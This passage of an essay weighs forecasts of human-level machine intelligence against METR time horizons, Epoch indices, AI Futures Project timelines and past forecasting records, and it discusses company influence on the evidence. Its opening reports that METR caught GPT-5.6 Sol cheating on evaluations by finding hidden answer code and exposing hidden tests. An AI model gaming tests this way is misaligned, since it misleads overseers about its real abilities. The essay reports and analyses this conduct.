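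Cheating adds to the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model found hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work with code that would reveal the hidden tests.

| What METR does with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
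|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of that widest interval is more than five years of work, at 2,000 hours a year. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That was sensible, but if forecasters use the trend to estimate a model's ability, they can't also use that model as new evidence for the trend.

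Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

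GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so some of the growth after it was easier to achieve, but that does not explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, already past the flat stretch. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days in the range where doublings are harder to achieve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, depends less on one set of tasks because it combines models' scores on many tests into one number. Epoch's figures from September 2026 show the best score rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Together those figures imply a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's recent rate. This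 agreement is reassuring about the measurements, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because both measures rely on tests that can be marked.

Forecasting human-level machine intelligence from any of this also requires assuming that the trend will continue, that the tasks resemble real work, and that someone knows what score would amount to human level. Each of these assumptions could repeat the first-step fallacy.

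### Will the trend continue?

Dreyfus complained that the early programs stalled after a first success. By Naam's account, the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, or roughly twelve doublings. The methods kept working as the tasks got longer, unlike those used in the chess and translation programs of the 1960s. Expecting a thirteenth doubling may be wrong, but it is an ordinary extrapolation from a sustained trend, whereas the first-step fallacy extrapolates from one early success.

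Ordinary extrapolations fail when the inputs driving the trend run short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the computing power used in training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the next few years. AI may counteract this slowdown by speeding up research.

The newest evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was also very uncertain.

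If that is right, a straight-line projection from the past could underestimate progress. But outsiders have little evidence to check it against, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. It had seen no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but was not confident about that.

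In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because a speedup for one person doesn't mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks have to be ones that can be marked automatically, and most jobs include a good deal of work that can't be. Developers also train models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best in subjects where answers can be marked this way, such as coding and mathematics. So the tests and the training may favour the same part of intellectual work.

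On 20 November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these tasks as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

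The usual training is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly confirm whether a new research direction, for example, was a good choice. There were only two exercises, and Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the weak results, thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Still, the models did badly at a part of research that METR's original tasks leave out. It would have been wrong to infer from their coding that they could design a useful test of AI.

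Developers have also begun to publish figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company finished research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is rapid improvement on work people wanted done, and it is evidence that progress is not confined to tests. But the averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models, and a researcher has to do all three.

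Naam used the same data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. At an 80% success rate, he puts the real-work horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Converting the latest capability scores into METR horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth as long. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. At one doubling every four months, performance on real work would then lag the charts by seven or eight months, which would hardly affect a forecast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts would suggest. If that is right, the lag is growing, and a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of months.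 Five months is too short to settle this, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

This assumption is the closest of the three to what Bar-Hillel described in 1960, when translation programs had handled the easy words but not the hard ones. But people can now track the success rate on the hard part, and at OpenAI it is rising.

### Does anyone know the threshold?

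Even if the trend continues and the tasks are representative, a forecaster has to say what horizon would count as human-level, and nobody has a good way to work that out.

The AI Futures Project forecasts an easier milestone, the "automated coder", meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say a huge weakness of their original method is that they don't know what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They have since added methods based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue. These don't depend on a horizon, but someone still has to decide how much speed-up or revenue corresponds to an automated coder.

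An earlier revision shows how much judgement is involved. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that threefold cut, or about 1.6 doublings, brought the date forward by about six months. He may well have been right to be impressed, but no measurement required the change, and a number chosen this way is closer to Minsky's "convinced" than to a measurement.

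Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks there is a more basic problem. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or is halfway to some goal, require a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. He argues that AI capability has no such scale. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

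If Lewis is right, current forecasters can't measure the remaining distance any better than the founders could. An excellent altimeter would tell Dreyfus's tree climber how fast he was rising, but not when he would reach the moon. The first-step fallacy persists most clearly in how present forecasts treat the threshold, though the best forecasters admit this.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

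Unlike the founders, some modern forecasters have made many small predictions that could be checked within a few years, so it is possible to see in which direction they tend to err.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by mid-2023. The forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress overall, but forecasters expected too little improvement on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

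The forecasts were also not very accurate. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where treating every possible answer as equally likely scores zero. The average for all comparable questions on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate on questions due in about two years than on those due within one. He doubted that some of the questions had much to do with AI progress, because several were about supercomputers that mostly run other kinds of calculation.

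Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, predicted the state of AI at the end of that year.

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
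| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The mathematics forecast is a little less impressive than it looks in the table. A new OpenAI model, o3, had raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey, so forecasters who knew about it had a smaller increase to predict. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion has a similar flaw, because part of it was already months out of date. Epoch AI calculates that forecasters who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that it would triple would still have predicted only $19 billion.

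These people were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and on revenue they were far too cautious. On public concern they were too bold.

Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they overestimated it. The Metaculus forecasters expected too little progress overall. The forecasts for 2025 were close on two of the five tests, too low on two others, and too high only on fixing software.

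The best-known forecast of the period, *AI 2027*, erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. They were grading their own forecast, and the result depends on the method, since taking the median over individual predictions instead of categories gives 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

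In November the group changed its assessment again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Public numbers show that the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what could be counted. It may still have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research, which matters most to its story, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this.

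All of these records cover questions that were settled within a few years, so none can show that anyone is good at dating human-level machine intelligence. In Epoch AI's review, about half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected a longer wait. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. A good record on short-term questions is a reason to trust a forecaster about benchmarks. By the Bayesian argument for discounting, it should also raise trust in the same person's timeline, but only a little.

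### Timelines in 2026

Current forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* about the debate that followed METR's report. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is a milestone for one profession. Its next milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the best human research team in the world with no AI.

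The survey that Epoch AI reviewed was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, seemingly including physical work. That is broader than human-level machine intelligence, which covers only intellectual work and need not be cheap. Epoch AI contrasts short timelines with those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AI will take several decades.

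| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 (late 2029 three months earlier) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| Epoch AI's survey respondents, for 2025 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Half expected it by 2030, 90% by 2040 |
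| Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's review | Not defined there | Several decades |

Differing definitions may explain some of the gap between the earliest and latest of these forecasts, since a company could replace its researchers years before a machine beat nearly every lawyer, architect and accountant. But definitions can't explain all of it, because the AI Futures Project expects superhuman researchers to lead quickly to machines that can do the other jobs, while people with long timelines don't. The survey also used the broadest milestone in the table, yet half of its respondents expected it by 2030.

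The evidence hasn't brought forecasters into agreement either. Michie's respondents in 1972 gave estimates ranging from within twenty years to more than fifty, and present forecasters differ about as widely, though they have much the same charts. Some, such as Erdil, can accept that progress on benchmarks is fast and still doubt that benchmarks measure the distance to human-level intelligence, and more benchmark results won't settle that question.

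The short forecasts have also been unstable. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November the whole group thought 2027 likely. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, and this group publishes its reasons each time. But it moved the date by more than a year because of one heavily redacted report, so it could presumably move the date back because of another.

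### Who supplies the evidence

The companies that build these models gain when people believe that much better ones are close. Anthropic opened its records to METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, which it had done by late November. Investors who expect machines to replace most office workers will pay more for a share than those who expect a better search engine. The field's founders had research grants and reputations at stake, which were small by comparison.

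This does not make the forecasts insincere. The AI Futures Project sells no AI models, and it has the shortest timelines in the table. Some of the most alarming statements also make poor advertising. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, as saying there is a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people.

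Commercial interest does more harm to the evidence that forecasters use. Developers decide which internal figures to publish, and they tune their models for the tests that customers and journalists watch. METR depends on their permission to publish. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says they changed none of its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. At Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that competitors could have used the material to speed up their own research. He may be right, but the redactions leave readers of the most influential evidence of 2026 relying on METR's judgement, much as readers in 1960 relied on Simon's, though METR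 at least published its uncertainty.
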